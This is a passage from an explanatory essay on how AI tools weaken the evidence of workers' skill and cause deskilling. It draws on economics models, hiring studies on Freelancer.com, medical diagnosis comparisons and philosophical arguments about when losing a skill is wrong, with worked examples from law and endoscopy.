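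How quickly people can relearn a skill may matter as much as how much of it they lose. Take the lawyer whose unassisted score fell from 80 to 45 over three years. If a week of drafting brings it back to 75, the firm can keep the model and schedule an occasional week of practice. If she needs another year, the firm has to decide much earlier how much drafting she should do herself. To find out how quickly skills return, researchers would have to keep testing people for weeks or months after taking the tool away.

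## What happens to hiring, pay and training when output no longer shows skill?

A firm needs to know how skilled its lawyers are before it can schedule practice for them. Firms rarely give their lawyers exams. Instead, they guess from the work who should get a raise, a promotion or a harder client, and rival firms do the same when deciding whom to recruit. If a model supplied part of the work, that work is weaker evidence of the lawyer's skill.

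### Guessing skill from output

The economist Bengt Holmström analysed how employers infer talent from output in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, first published in 1982. In his model, nobody knows how talented a manager is, including the manager. Her output each year is the sum of her talent, her effort and some luck, and employers see only the total. They work out how much effort to expect from someone in her position, subtract it, and treat the rest as evidence of talent. Competition between employers then sets her pay at what they expect her to produce next year.

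Workers care how their performance today will affect their later pay, which economists call "career concerns". These concerns make people work hard even when no contract rewards it. A worker can't fool employers into overrating her talent, because they expect the extra effort and allow for it. But if she slacks, she will look less talented than she is, and Holmström compares her position to a rat race. The pressure is greatest early in a career, when employers know least about her talent and each result changes their estimate most.

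How much they learn from a result depends on how much of it is luck. Suppose that skill among junior lawyers has a variance of 100, so a typical lawyer is about 10 points from the average, and that luck adds noise with a variance of 25. A memo's quality is skill plus noise, so its variance is 125. The share of the variation in skill that output explains is

Cov(skill, output)² ÷ (Var(skill) × Var(output)) = 100² ÷ (100 × 125) = 80%.

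Now the firm buys a model. The lawyers rely on it, so each point of skill adds only half a point to a memo. The model also adds an amount that is unrelated to the lawyer's skill and that the partner can't see. This amount has a variance of 100, and it varies because some lawyers use the model more than others and some drafts happen to suit the case. Output now has a variance of 25 + 100 + 25 = 150 and a covariance with skill of 50, so it explains 50² ÷ (100 × 150), or about 17%, of the variance in skill.

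If the partner knows exactly how much the model added, he can subtract it. The remainder is half of skill plus noise, with a variance of 50, and it explains 50² ÷ (100 × 50) = 50% of the variance in skill.

| | Skill explained by output | Average rise in the partner's estimate if she is 10 points more skilled | Memos he must read to learn as much as from one unaided memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 80% | 8 points | 1 |
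| Tool, contribution hidden | 17% | 1.7 points | 20 |
| Tool, contribution known | 50% | 5 points | 4 |

Disclosure therefore restores only part of the signal. It removes the uncertainty about what the tool added, but the lawyer's skill still affects the memo only half as much as it used to, while luck affects it as much as before. Even 50% is too high, because it assumes the partner knows exactly how much the tool contributed, and a statement that the lawyer "used AI for drafting" is much vaguer than that.

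The last column assumes that the tool's contribution varies from memo to memo and so averages out. It won't if one lawyer always relies on the model more than her colleagues do. In the extreme case, where the help differs between lawyers but each lawyer gets the same amount on every memo, the partner could read a thousand memos and still explain only 20% of the variation in skill, because he would keep mistaking reliance on the model for ability.

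The weaker signal also reduces how much hard work raises future pay. If pay equals expected output, as Holmström assumes, an extra point of output this year raises next year's pay by 0.8 points without the tool, 0.5 with a visible tool and 0.17, about a fifth as much, with a hidden one. *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* argues that a good contract sets total incentives, including those from career concerns. A firm could therefore respond with larger bonuses for this year's output, but those would also pay workers for what the tool did.

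Some of the effort that people stop making may have had little value. Holmström notes that if schooling only signalled ability, students would still work hard for grades, but that work would be entirely wasted. A junior lawyer who spent late evenings drafting, however, was also learning her job, so less of that effort would mean less training.

An employer who requires workers to disclose their AI use learns more about them, but they may use the tool less. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, workers switched from their own first answer to the AI's recommendation in about 30.5% of cases when nobody could see them relying on it, and in 26.2% when evaluators could.

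### Cover letters after ChatGPT

The best evidence that a hiring signal has weakened comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, the economist Anaïs Galdin says employers there get around 60 applications within a few minutes. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs, with bids between $30 and $250. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it was tailored to the job, and used click data to measure how long the applicant spent on it.

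| | Before language models | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in price that would help an applicant as much as a better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Cut in price that would help as much as a better reputation score | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point on the proposal | +1.7 percentage points | None |

"Better" here means one standard deviation better, and "after" means after March 2024. The five-star figures cover only freelancers who got the job.

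Most applicants had spent less than two minutes on a proposal, so it is a little surprising that a proposal was ever worth $25. Galdin and Silbert attribute its value to the effort it showed. Applicants who took the trouble to read the posting and respond to it tended to do the job well. Employers paid for tailoring, but Galdin and Silbert found no clear sign that they paid for general writing quality.

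In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes proposals. Proposals written with it averaged 11.88 points, compared with 5.16 for all proposals before language models, and among these AI-written proposals, the ones applicants spent more time on scored lower. The time an applicant spent still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see it directly and could no longer infer it from the proposal.

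Employers seem to have turned from proposals to reputation, which is sensible. But newcomers have no reviews, and a careful proposal used to be one of the few ways they could stand out, so the change probably hurts able beginners most.

Galdin and Silbert also built a model of the market to estimate what would happen if proposals carried no information. Employers would hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages would fall by 5%. Able freelancers tend to have higher costs, so they can't easily win by cutting their prices. Employers would lose little, because they would pay less for the weaker workers they hired. These results are simulated, and real proposals kept more than half of their dollar value, so the actual shift was presumably smaller. The website is also an unusual labour market because almost every employer hires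 a stranger for a single task, whereas a law firm sees its juniors every day.

Two other papers on cover letters report seemingly conflicting results on whether AI helps the applicant. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to Freelancer.com's tool made letters more tailored and brought more callbacks. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved letters but brought no more interviews. In the second paper, the gains were concentrated in standard passages that have little influence on recruiters, which may explain the difference and fits Galdin and Silbert's finding that employers never valued polish much.

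Both papers found that weaker applicants' letters improved most. *Labor market signals* also found that recruiters who learned about the use of language models placed more value on good letters that applicants had written themselves. That helps an honest applicant only if the recruiter can identify those letters.

### Interviews and the value of understanding

An employer who can't trust written work can question applicants in person. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) models what happens when universities do this. An applicant chooses between studying her field deeply and studying it shallowly while AI writes her papers. A recruiter sees only how many papers she has and whether she passed an interview. Applicants who understand the field always pass, and those who don't are caught with probability τ.

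Suppose a job is worth 100 to an applicant, and deep study takes extra effort that she values at 40. Deep study then leaves her with 60. If the interview catches 90% of applicants who don't understand the material, the shallow route gets her the job one time in ten, so it is worth 10 on average. If the interview catches only 30%, the shallow route is worth 70 and she should take it. In general, when recruiters hire those who pass, deep study is at least as good as the shallow route if τW ≥ δ, where τ is the share of applicants without understanding whom the interview catches, W is the value of the job and δ is the value she puts on the extra effort.

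Pal and Park also find, more surprisingly, that a good interview may not be enough. Suppose every applicant studies shallowly. Recruiters know this, so they treat every pass as luck and, if papers alone don't justify a job, hire nobody. If one applicant studied deeply, her pass would look like everyone else's, and her effort would be wasted. This can happen however much recruiters value understanding. With the same interview and the same values, it can also happen that most applicants study deeply and a pass is good evidence. Which outcome a profession gets depends on what applicants and recruiters expect of each other.

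If recruiters value papers enough to hire for papers alone, the interview no longer affects who is hired. Everyone who could study deeply takes the shallow route instead, and none of the people hired understand the field. In Pal and Park's numerical example, where the interview catches 90% of candidates who don't understand the field, 98% of those hired do understand it when everyone who can study deeply does so.

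The model is purely theoretical, and it doesn't account for able people who interview badly. But some mathematicians and computer scientists already want changes in line with its conclusions. Pal and Park describe a summit on the mathematics PhD that recommended giving less weight to the text of a dissertation and more to its in-person defence. A working group in theoretical computer science proposed that committees read at most three works per applicant and ask for "chalk talks", in which the applicant explains her work at a blackboard.

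Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected it to be harder to get an academic post.

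These forecasts don't show that universities have hired fewer mathematicians. Some respondents may have meant that they no longer want to stay. Worried people may also have been more likely to fill in the form, which was open from 17 September to 8 October 2026. But nearly all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to more than 700 open problems, so a later survey might have found more pessimism. Even if the forecasts are wrong, a student who thinks that understanding will not get her a job has less reason to acquire it, and a committee that expects students to think this way has less reason to trust that a pass shows understanding.

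### Who pays for a beginner's practice?

Interviews can help an employer find people who have a skill, but those people first need a chance to acquire it. Law firms have traditionally trained juniors by giving them routine drafting that clients paid for. A model can now do much of that drafting.

Suppose a junior lawyer who drafts everything with a model produces $20,000 more work a year than one who drafts by hand, so the firm gains $60,000 over three years. Suppose also that she never learns to find the important clauses in a contract herself, which makes her work worth $30,000 a year less for the next ten years, or $300,000 in all. A firm that was sure of keeping her for those ten years would make her practise that skill. A firm that expects to keep her for only one of them loses $30,000, so it still comes out $30,000 ahead by letting her use the model, although everyone together is $240,000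 worse off.

The other $270,000 falls on the lawyer and her later employers. Those employers will pay her less if they can see what she lacks, and otherwise they will pay for skill they don't get. Economists call a cost like this an externality, because the firm that causes it doesn't bear it.

Gary Becker gave the standard answer to this problem in *Human Capital* (1964). Workers benefit from skills they can take elsewhere, so they should be willing to pay for them by accepting lower wages while they train. The junior lawyer could offer to work for $20,000 a year less at a firm that makes her draft by hand. But this works only if she knows what she would otherwise lose, can afford the pay cut, and can show later employers that she has the skill. When tool use is hidden, practice brings her only about a fifth of its former reward, so even trainees who would have accepted lower wages have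 less reason to do so.

Firms still have some reasons to train people. They need future partners, and they may have to pay for errors that unskilled reviewers miss. These reasons are stronger in a firm where people stay for decades than in one where most juniors leave after three years.

Similar pressures may divide research assistants. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), a model of the jobs that American graduates take before a doctorate, predicts that professors who want as many papers as possible will train their assistants as "research production managers" who oversee AI. It also predicts that applicants will need to produce more work, and more original work, to prove their quality. That would make the period before a doctorate longer and more demanding, and a longer apprenticeship is easier for people with money.

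### How better tools can lower output

The model makes each lawyer more productive, but the law firm's gain may not last. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows that better assistance can lower output in the long run, even when it never makes anyone less productive at their current level of skill.

In their model, the input to a task is

x = e + h(s, a),

where e is the worker's effort, s her skill and a the assistance she gets from AI. The function h rises with both skill and assistance, so either can take the place of effort. Output p(x) rises with input, but each extra unit adds no more than the one before, and each unit of effort costs her γ. She chooses the effort that maximises p(x) − γe today, without thinking about its effect on her skill. This means that she works until input reaches a certain level, x*, and then stops. If skill and assistance already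 bring her to x*, she makes no effort at all.

Workers move up skill levels faster when they make more effort, and they move down at a constant rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skilled workers bring 10 points of input to a task and unskilled workers bring none. Each of the first 10 points of input adds 10 to output, and each later point adds 8. Workers add a point of effort only if it raises output by more than 9, so they all stop once input reaches 10. If unskilled workers make 5 points of effort, they gain skill as fast as skilled workers lose it, and in the long run half of all workers are skilled. If they make no effort, they gain skill only a ninth as fast as skilled workers lose it, and in the long run one in ten is skilled.

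| Input from AI | Effort by unskilled workers | Output, unskilled | Output, skilled | Share skilled in the long run | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 65% | 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 140 | 50% | 120 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 180 | 10% | 108 |
| 15 | 0 | 140 | 220 | 10% | 148 |

When AI's input rises from 5 to 10, skilled workers produce more and unskilled workers produce the same. Average output still falls from 120 to 108, because far fewer workers are skilled. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. An even better tool raises the average again because it can produce good results without skilled workers.

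Aouad and colleagues prove that output falls in this way in some cases if learning is more sensitive to assistance than output is and skills fade quickly. They expect the problem mostly with advanced or newly learned skills, and think it unlikely with basic ones that people hardly forget. They call the loss deskilling, but the mechanism in their model is closer to never-skilling, because AI reduces the effort through which people learn or relearn skills and doesn't make them forget faster.

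Assistance can also lower output when the tool is unreliable, even if nobody's skill changes. Suppose an unskilled worker has to decide how hard to work before she knows whether the tool will succeed. Doing the task herself is worth 100 and takes effort she values at 20, which leaves 80. If the tool does the task perfectly 75% of the time and otherwise produces nothing, relying on it is worth 75, so she does the work herself and output is 100. If the tool improves to 85%, she relies on it, and average output falls to 85. She is better off, with 85 rather than 80, but her employer gets less. Output would not fall if she could see whether the tool had failed and then do the task herself.

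It takes skill to notice when an automated tool fails, and Aouad and colleagues show how this can divide a workforce. Skilled workers notice the failure, do the work themselves and so keep learning, while unskilled workers miss it, rely on the tool anyway and stay unskilled. Under some conditions, this leaves many workers with high or low skill and few in between.

The model shows that such losses are possible but does not estimate how common they are. Aouad and colleagues prove that the fall in output can be arbitrarily large, but only by choosing suitable functions, and nobody has measured those functions in a law firm. The fall can still happen if the assumptions are relaxed so that workers think ahead about their skill, and in a weaker form if each extra hour of effort is harder than the last.

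The model also has no wages and no firms that decide how much AI to provide. Aouad and colleagues cite another 2026 model, by Siderius, Shumsky and Taylor, in which the most profitable use of AI can reduce skill in the long run. So the profit motive may not lead firms to protect their workers' skills.

### When tools reveal skill or open a profession

The worked example assumed that what the tool adds does not depend on the lawyer's skill. Crowston and Bolici, whose review of deskilling appeared at the start, give a reason to doubt this. In their model of working with AI, a person prompts the system, evaluates its output and edits it. Each step can take a lot of skill or very little. A job loses skill if workers can type a simple request and accept the answer, but it may gain skill if they have to describe a difficult problem, notice what is wrong with the answer and repair it.

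If those steps take skill, better workers get more out of the tool, and what it adds is also evidence of their ability. Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* presents a similar argument by the economist Bo Cowgill. He thinks that generative AI can either make the signals recruiters rely on less informative or reveal skill more clearly, depending on a "covariance term". In the worked example, the relevant covariance is between a lawyer's skill and what the tool adds to her memo. The table keeps every other number the same and leaves the tool hidden.

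| Correlation between skill and the tool's contribution | Skill explained by output |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (weaker workers gain more) | 0% |
| 0 | 17% |
| 0.5 (stronger workers gain more) | 50% |
| 0.9 | 82% |

A correlation of 0.5 helps the partner as much as knowing exactly what the tool did, and at 0.9 he learns slightly more from an assisted memo than he used to learn from an unaided one. The medical coders described earlier belong in the lower half of this table because experienced coders gained more from the tool. The customer support agents belong in or near the top row because novices gained most. An employer therefore can't assume that AI has ruined her evidence of skill without finding out who gains from the tool in her line of work.

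There is also a case for welcoming the top row. If a tool lets weaker workers produce good work, more people can do the job and customers may pay less for it. The non-programmers who built web pages in Campero's experiment could do work that used to require training. An employer who only needs web pages loses nothing if she can't tell them apart from programmers. On this view, hiring by unaided skill would favor people who could afford the training over people who can now do the work without it.

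That argument is good when the tool does the job. It works less well for the freelancers on Freelancer.com, because AI improved their applications, which doesn't show that they can complete the task. In Galdin and Silbert's simulated market, employers hire more people from the bottom fifth because they can no longer identify them, and that is a much less attractive way to open a profession.

Crowston and Bolici's model also suggests a better test for jobs where people will always have a tool. The firm could give every applicant the same tool, the same contract and a draft with several planted errors, and see who finds the errors. Differences in access to tools then couldn't distort the result. The test would directly measure how well applicants evaluate and edit, and those who had learned these skills without much drafting would have a fair chance to show them.

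It would not show how the next generation will learn to evaluate a draft. If beginners can learn this from the model's drafts, the profession can admit more of them and keep its standards. If they first have to write their own drafts, Aouad and colleagues' split becomes more likely. Lawyers who joined before the model would keep catching its errors and stay in practice, while those who joined after it would sign memos of similar quality and fall further behind.

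## When is it wrong to let a skill be lost?

A profession has a problem if its newer members can't catch a model's errors, but plenty of skills disappear without causing problems. Few adults can shoe a horse or set type by hand, and nobody blames them for it. Anyone who objects to deskilling has to explain what the skill was good for and who is worse off without it.

### The case for letting skills go

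The usual example of a harmless loss is bookkeepers' skill at adding long columns of figures by hand, which the pocket calculator made unnecessary. Most bookkeepers today couldn't add as fast by hand, but their totals are more reliable. A clerk who had spent years getting fast did lose something when calculators arrived, though hardly anyone now wants the skill back.

Defenders of automation can appeal to two principles. One is that effort has no value in itself. A surgeon who refused a better instrument because it made the operation too easy would be putting her pride ahead of her patient. The other is that professionals owe clients the best result they can reasonably get. A client who pays for advice on a supply contract hasn't offered to pay for a junior lawyer's training, and he could fairly complain if the firm gave him a worse memo so that she could practise.

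Both principles are convincing for a single memo. But the firm will also owe good results to the clients it has in ten years. If it always does what is best for the current client, it may have nobody left who can help later clients when the tool is wrong. Whether that matters depends on how often the tool will be wrong and whether a skilled person would notice.

### When the tool fails

The most practical objection to deskilling is that skill is a safeguard. Tools break, disappear and make mistakes, and someone then has to do the task or spot the error. If a failure would do serious harm and there is no other backup, people should keep the skill.

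*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a philosophical proposal from 2026, includes an argument about an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics over a wide area. The risk of such a disaster is a good reason to preserve skills that work without electricity, but a poor reason to keep doctors skilled at reading colonoscope images, because a pulse that disabled the AI would also disable the camera.

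Ordinary mistakes are a better test of the argument, and a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 makes the argument harder to defend. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, asks for information about a patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

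Suppose a physician checks each of the system's diagnoses against her own, and that their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 cases of each kind, the results would be:

| | Very hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | 38 |
| Only the AI right | 53 | 42 |
| Only the physician right | 6 | 9 |
| Neither right | 11 | 11 |

When either the physician or the AI is right about a very hard case, but not both, the AI is right nine times in ten. A physician who trusted herself in every disagreement would lose all the benefit of the system. She improves on it only if she can recognise the six cases in which she is right and it is wrong. There may be fewer than six, because she will often be wrong about the same cases as the AI.

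The cases were simulated, and the study did not measure whether patients got better treatment or recovered more often. The physicians also worked alone, although specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard, so the gap overstates what a patient would gain. But the use of simulated cases can't fully explain the AI's advantage. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center that included real emergency patients, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. In both studies, however, people had already examined the patients and recorded their findings. A doctor who has lost the ability to notice that a patient looks worse than the chart suggests would therefore be dangerous with either system.

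When we judge the safeguard argument, we also have to count the harm done by keeping the skill. Suppose that without the AI, doctors who stay in practice solve 36% of very hard cases and doctors who are out of practice solve 20%, and that the AI is unavailable for 1% of cases. Out of 10,000 cases, the AI would be unavailable for 100, and doctors in practice would solve 16 more of these than doctors out of practice would. But if they stayed in practice by handling 5% of all cases without the AI, they would solve 180 of those 500 cases, 235 fewer than the 415 the AI would have solved.

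Doctors could avoid that drawback by practising on old cases with known answers, similar to those in Microsoft's benchmark. The safeguard argument is therefore a reason for hospitals to pay for such practice, but rarely to withhold a better tool from a patient.

Hospitals also need skilled people to check how well the system works. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess that will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. If physicians could no longer evaluate patients independently, a hospital would lose one way of noticing that a new version of the system was worse than the old one. But a hospital needs only some experts for these checks, so the need for them is not a reason for every doctor to keep the skill.

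### Practice and moral judgement

The philosopher Shannon Vallor is more concerned with how practice shapes a person's character. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), she starts from Aristotle's view that people become virtuous by habit. An honest person wants to tell the truth and also knows whom to tell, when and how. She learned this through repeated practice, at first by imitating someone honest. Vallor calls this know-how moral skill. It is necessary for virtue but not sufficient, because a person can have it and use it unreliably or for bad reasons.

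Vallor argues that soldiers learn restraint by making decisions about force. If machines make more of those decisions, soldiers may get too little practice to learn it, and good intentions won't make up for the missing skill. She thinks this risk remains even if a person supervises the weapon and can step in. She fears that the military could then lose the ideals that distinguish soldiers from criminals and mercenaries and help soldiers return to civilian life.

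Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, extends the argument to new media and social robots. The argument could also apply to a law firm. Suppose a contract lets a client walk away over a trivial delay, which would ruin a small supplier. Someone has to decide whether the firm's memo to the client should mention this, and how bluntly. If the firm leaves this decision to the model in every draft, the junior lawyer gets less practice in a kind of judgement her clients may one day badly need.

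It is uncertain whether moral skill really fades in this way. The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan, notes that these technologies are too new for a long-term study and proposes that social psychologists test the argument's factual claims by experiment. Vallor herself says that whether a technology deskills anyone depends on how people use it, and that technology could also improve moral skills. People in the 1920s worried that the telephone would ruin their ability to deal with one another. People can also practise honesty in many places, so the argument is most convincing for judgements that they can practise only at work, such as a soldier's restraint under fire.

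In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) argues against Vallor that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing the right traits. In a law firm, this could happen if the model sent its memos straight to clients. Every lawyer might be as conscientious as before, but none of them would see the paragraph about the supplier in time to object. The firm would have to put someone back in a position to stop a memo, since more moral practice wouldn't help.

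*AI and the Automation of Wisdom* sets a much higher standard, under which using AI is acceptable only when it supports people's own moral and intellectual development. That seems too strict. Saving a bookkeeper an hour is reason enough to use a calculator, even if she spends that hour watching television.

### Skills for running a life

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* proposes that people should avoid losing the skills that make up their autonomy, as individuals or as a community. These include the general ability to make informed decisions over a lifetime and the skills a community needs to govern itself democratically. The proposal also covers capacities that AI can't simulate, such as moral cognition. It would explain why using a robot vacuum cleaner seems fine, while letting a language model choose whom to date or write one's first academic essay seems wrong.

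The argument from autonomy starts from the claim that it is good for people to direct their own lives. To do that, they have to be able to weigh options, and they can lose that ability, or never gain it, if a model does the weighing. So they have a reason to make some decisions themselves even when the model would choose better. This conflicts with the principle that only the result matters, because part of the value of a choice of partner or career lies in having made it oneself.

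But people have always asked friends and parents about such decisions, often with good results. The result seems to depend on whether the person just takes the answer or uses the advice to think. Similarly, in the learning experiments described earlier, people who asked an assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who asked it for answers.

The category of skills that AI can't simulate is less stable. If we protect a skill because AI can't simulate it, that reason disappears once AI can. Moral judgement seems worth keeping even then, because people need it to run their own lives, but that reason puts it with the other decision-making skills.

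The proposal also appeals to the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future, which means that adults shouldn't close off a child's options before she is old enough to choose among them. A pupil who never learns to write an argument loses options she can't yet value. The argument is weaker for a trainee lawyer because she is an adult, though she too has to decide whether to acquire a skill before she knows what it will be worth.

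Most professional skills aren't fundamental in this sense. People can direct their own lives without knowing how to draft a termination memo or find an adenoma, but they do need to be able to understand a contract they are about to sign.

### Mastery and bargaining power

A skill can also be valuable to the person who has it. Vallor thinks it would be sad if people could no longer make beautiful and useful objects by hand, even if machines could make them all. Work is where most adults have the time to become really good at something, so a tool that removes the difficult part of a job may take away their best chance at mastery, as well as the achievements discussed earlier.

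People can still pursue mastery in their spare time, as millions do with chess, although computers have beaten the best players for decades. But a hobby gets a few hours a week while a career gets forty, and few hobbies produce something that other people need. A stronger objection to calling the loss of a skill wrong is that a loss can be sad without wronging anyone. A client who accepts a better memo from a model does not wrong the lawyer who would have enjoyed writing it, though her firm might wrong her if it recruited her by promising to teach her the craft.

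Deskilling can also leave workers poorer and less independent, in ways that depend on which meaning of the word applies. If tools make drafting easier everywhere, the market price of drafting falls, even for lawyers who draft as well as ever. If one lawyer forgets how to draft while other firms still need the skill, her own options shrink. If another firm would once have paid her $120,000 but would now pay only $90,000, her employer no longer has to offer $120,000 to keep her, however good her assisted memos are.

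Defenders of automation can fairly answer that nobody has a right to high pay just because their skill is scarce. Clients pay for that scarcity, and a tool that lets more people do the work harms established lawyers only as new competitors do. This answer is good when the whole market changes, but less convincing when an employer orders a lawyer to use a tool and then pays her less because she has come to depend on it.

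### What concealment adds

These objections apply even when no one has hidden anything. The attribution problem adds some other wrongs, because good assisted work can make it hard to see that a tool was used or that a skill has been lost.

A client who pays for a lawyer's judgement but gets a model's draft that the lawyer barely read has been misled about what he bought, even if the advice is sound. Telling him that a model wrote the draft and a lawyer reviewed it removes most of the deception, but he will probably still assume that the lawyer could have written it herself. To correct that assumption, the firm would have to tell him how well its reviewers do without the tool, which it may not know.

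The lawyer may also be unaware that she is losing her skill. She sees only her assisted work, which keeps improving, and she can't agree to a loss she hasn't noticed. Telling clients about the model doesn't help her notice it. She needs to see her unassisted results early enough to act on them.

Full disclosure does least to correct an unfair division of gains and blame. Even if everyone knew exactly what the model did and how much skill the lawyer had lost, the firm could still keep the savings while she signed the memos and answered for errors she could no longer spot. To fix this, the firm would have to share the savings or take on more of the liability.

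Colleagues can suffer from hidden tool use too. Karl de Fine Licht (2026), in *AI Workslop*, examines AI-generated work that looks adequate but lacks the substance the task requires. He cites a survey of American desk workers by Liebscher and colleagues in which 52.5% admitted sending AI-generated work that they thought was poor, unhelpful or low-effort. In the previous month, 37.6% had received such work, and these recipients estimated that dealing with it took about 3.3 hours a month.

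De Fine Licht argues that passing on such work is wrong when it imposes a substantial burden on others that the sender could reasonably have prevented and that wouldn't have arisen anyway. By this standard, a lawyer plainly acts wrongly if she saves thirty minutes by sending a colleague an unchecked draft that takes him an hour to repair. She would still need a justification if the repair took only twenty minutes, because de Fine Licht holds that the reason not to harm someone is generally stronger than the reason to produce an equal benefit. If the two had agreed to exchange rough drafts, she would usually have done nothing wrong.

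He even thinks sending rough AI-assisted work can be a duty in rare cases, when it is the least harmful way to prevent something much worse, such as severe burnout. He rules this out when it would put clients or patients at serious risk, since they usually haven't agreed to the arrangement and can't easily bear the harm.

The recipient can't tell from a hollow memo how hard its sender tried. De Fine Licht stresses that an earnest worker without enough time or training may produce the same text as a lazy one. People need to know the subject to see where a model's output is shallow or slightly wrong, so a lawyer who has lost that knowledge may pass on bad work despite checking it carefully. She then deserves less blame, and her manager, who controls deadlines, training and task assignments, may deserve more.

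Careless work can also give one person practice that another needed. The colleague who repairs the memo gets the practice its sender missed, and if he tells no one, the sender gets the credit. A year later, the partner may be surprised to find that the colleague is the one who can negotiate.

### A calculator, a specialist and a trainee

The grounds apply very differently from one skill to another. The table compares a person who does arithmetic with a calculator, a specialist who uses AI to find growths in the bowel, and a trainee who has a model write their first legal memos.

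| | Arithmetic | Specialist | Trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard if the tool fails | Weak, since a spare is cheap | Strong where doctors sometimes work without AI | Strong, since she has to check drafts |
| Moral judgement | Hardly any | Little in detection itself | Some, in how to advise a client |
| Running one's own life | Weak beyond basic number sense | Weak | Weak for drafting, stronger for reasoning |
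| Mastery | Weak for most people | Strong after decades of practice | Strong, since she never acquires it |
| Bargaining position | Weak now, strong for clerks once | Moderate, since she still performs the procedure | Strong, since she has few other skills to offer |
| Who chose the loss? | Mostly the user | Mostly the hospital | Mostly the firm |
| Who bears it? | The user | Patients | The trainee, later employers and clients |
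| Can it be reversed? | Yes, with some practice | Perhaps quickly | Only by learning late |

The calculator is harmless partly because schools still teach children what division means and when to use it. An adult who has forgotten long division can therefore still tell that a restaurant bill of $4,000 must be wrong. A student who had never learned any arithmetic would be much more like the trainee, so the calculator is a poor precedent for letting a tool take over before its user has learned the basics.

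For the specialist, it matters whether patients gain more from the AI than they lose from her reduced skill. If she finds more cancers with the AI than she used to find alone, most of them have no reason to complain. At the Polish centres described earlier, though, doctors used AI for only some colonoscopies. If detection fell there because the doctors had lost skill, the patients examined without AI got worse examinations because of the tool and none of its benefit. They hadn't chosen this and had no way of knowing about it.

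The trainee has the most serious complaint, although she hasn't lost anything she once had. She may have agreed to use the model, but she probably didn't know what she was giving up, and she could have lost the job by refusing. If she discovers at thirty-five that she never learned basic drafting, she will have to learn it while paid as a senior lawyer, from people who may no longer remember how to teach it. A firm that can foresee this wrongs her if it says nothing and keeps the savings, but not if it hires her openly to supervise a model, pays her fairly for that, and leaves her another way into ordinary practice.

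Letting a skill go is usually acceptable when the person who makes the choice also bears the consequences and can change her mind. It is hardest to defend when an employer makes the choice, someone else bears the consequences, and nobody can see the loss until it is hard to repair. The amount of skill lost and the quality of the tool don't settle whether the loss is wrong.

### Practice, tests and consent

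Scheduled practice without the tool helps most with the safeguard, mastery and a worker's bargaining position, because all three require her to have the skill. Firms can use closed files for this, so that no client gets a worse memo. The practice should resemble the work she must do when the tool fails. A lawyer who needs to find a model's mistakes should practise finding planted errors in drafts as well as writing her own drafts. For Vallor's purposes, practice would also have to include difficult decisions about what to tell the client, which firms could easily leave out because they are hard to mark.

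Practice takes paid time, and a firm under pressure will be tempted to cancel it, but testing gives the firm a reason to keep it. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, explains six recommendations on training doctors to use AI, which the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published in December 2025. Doctors should have basic competence in ordinary endoscopy before they use AI, and they should learn not to rely on it exclusively. Hospitals should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI. At least 90% of those who voted supported each recommendation.

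That agreement reflects expert opinion, because the society found no prospective studies to base its advice on. It also made no recommendation on whether trainees should use AI from the start or only after learning the basics, the question that matters most for never-skilling.

Detection rates measured while doctors use AI can hide a fall in the doctors' own skill. Mori and colleagues suggest that hospitals might need a "washout" period, in which doctors work without AI to reveal how it has affected their ability. If the results are bad, the hospital can consider withdrawing the tool.

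If AI helps patients, they lose that benefit during a washout, though the benefit is less certain than the trials suggest. Mori and colleagues cite an analysis of non-randomised studies in which AI did not improve detection in ordinary practice. The number of patients a test needs is a bigger obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in Poland, a hospital would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies from before the AI was introduced and another 820 from after. A large department could manage that, but an individual doctor would take years. Testing her on recorded cases with known answers would be much faster, but it wouldn't show whether she stays attentive with real patients.

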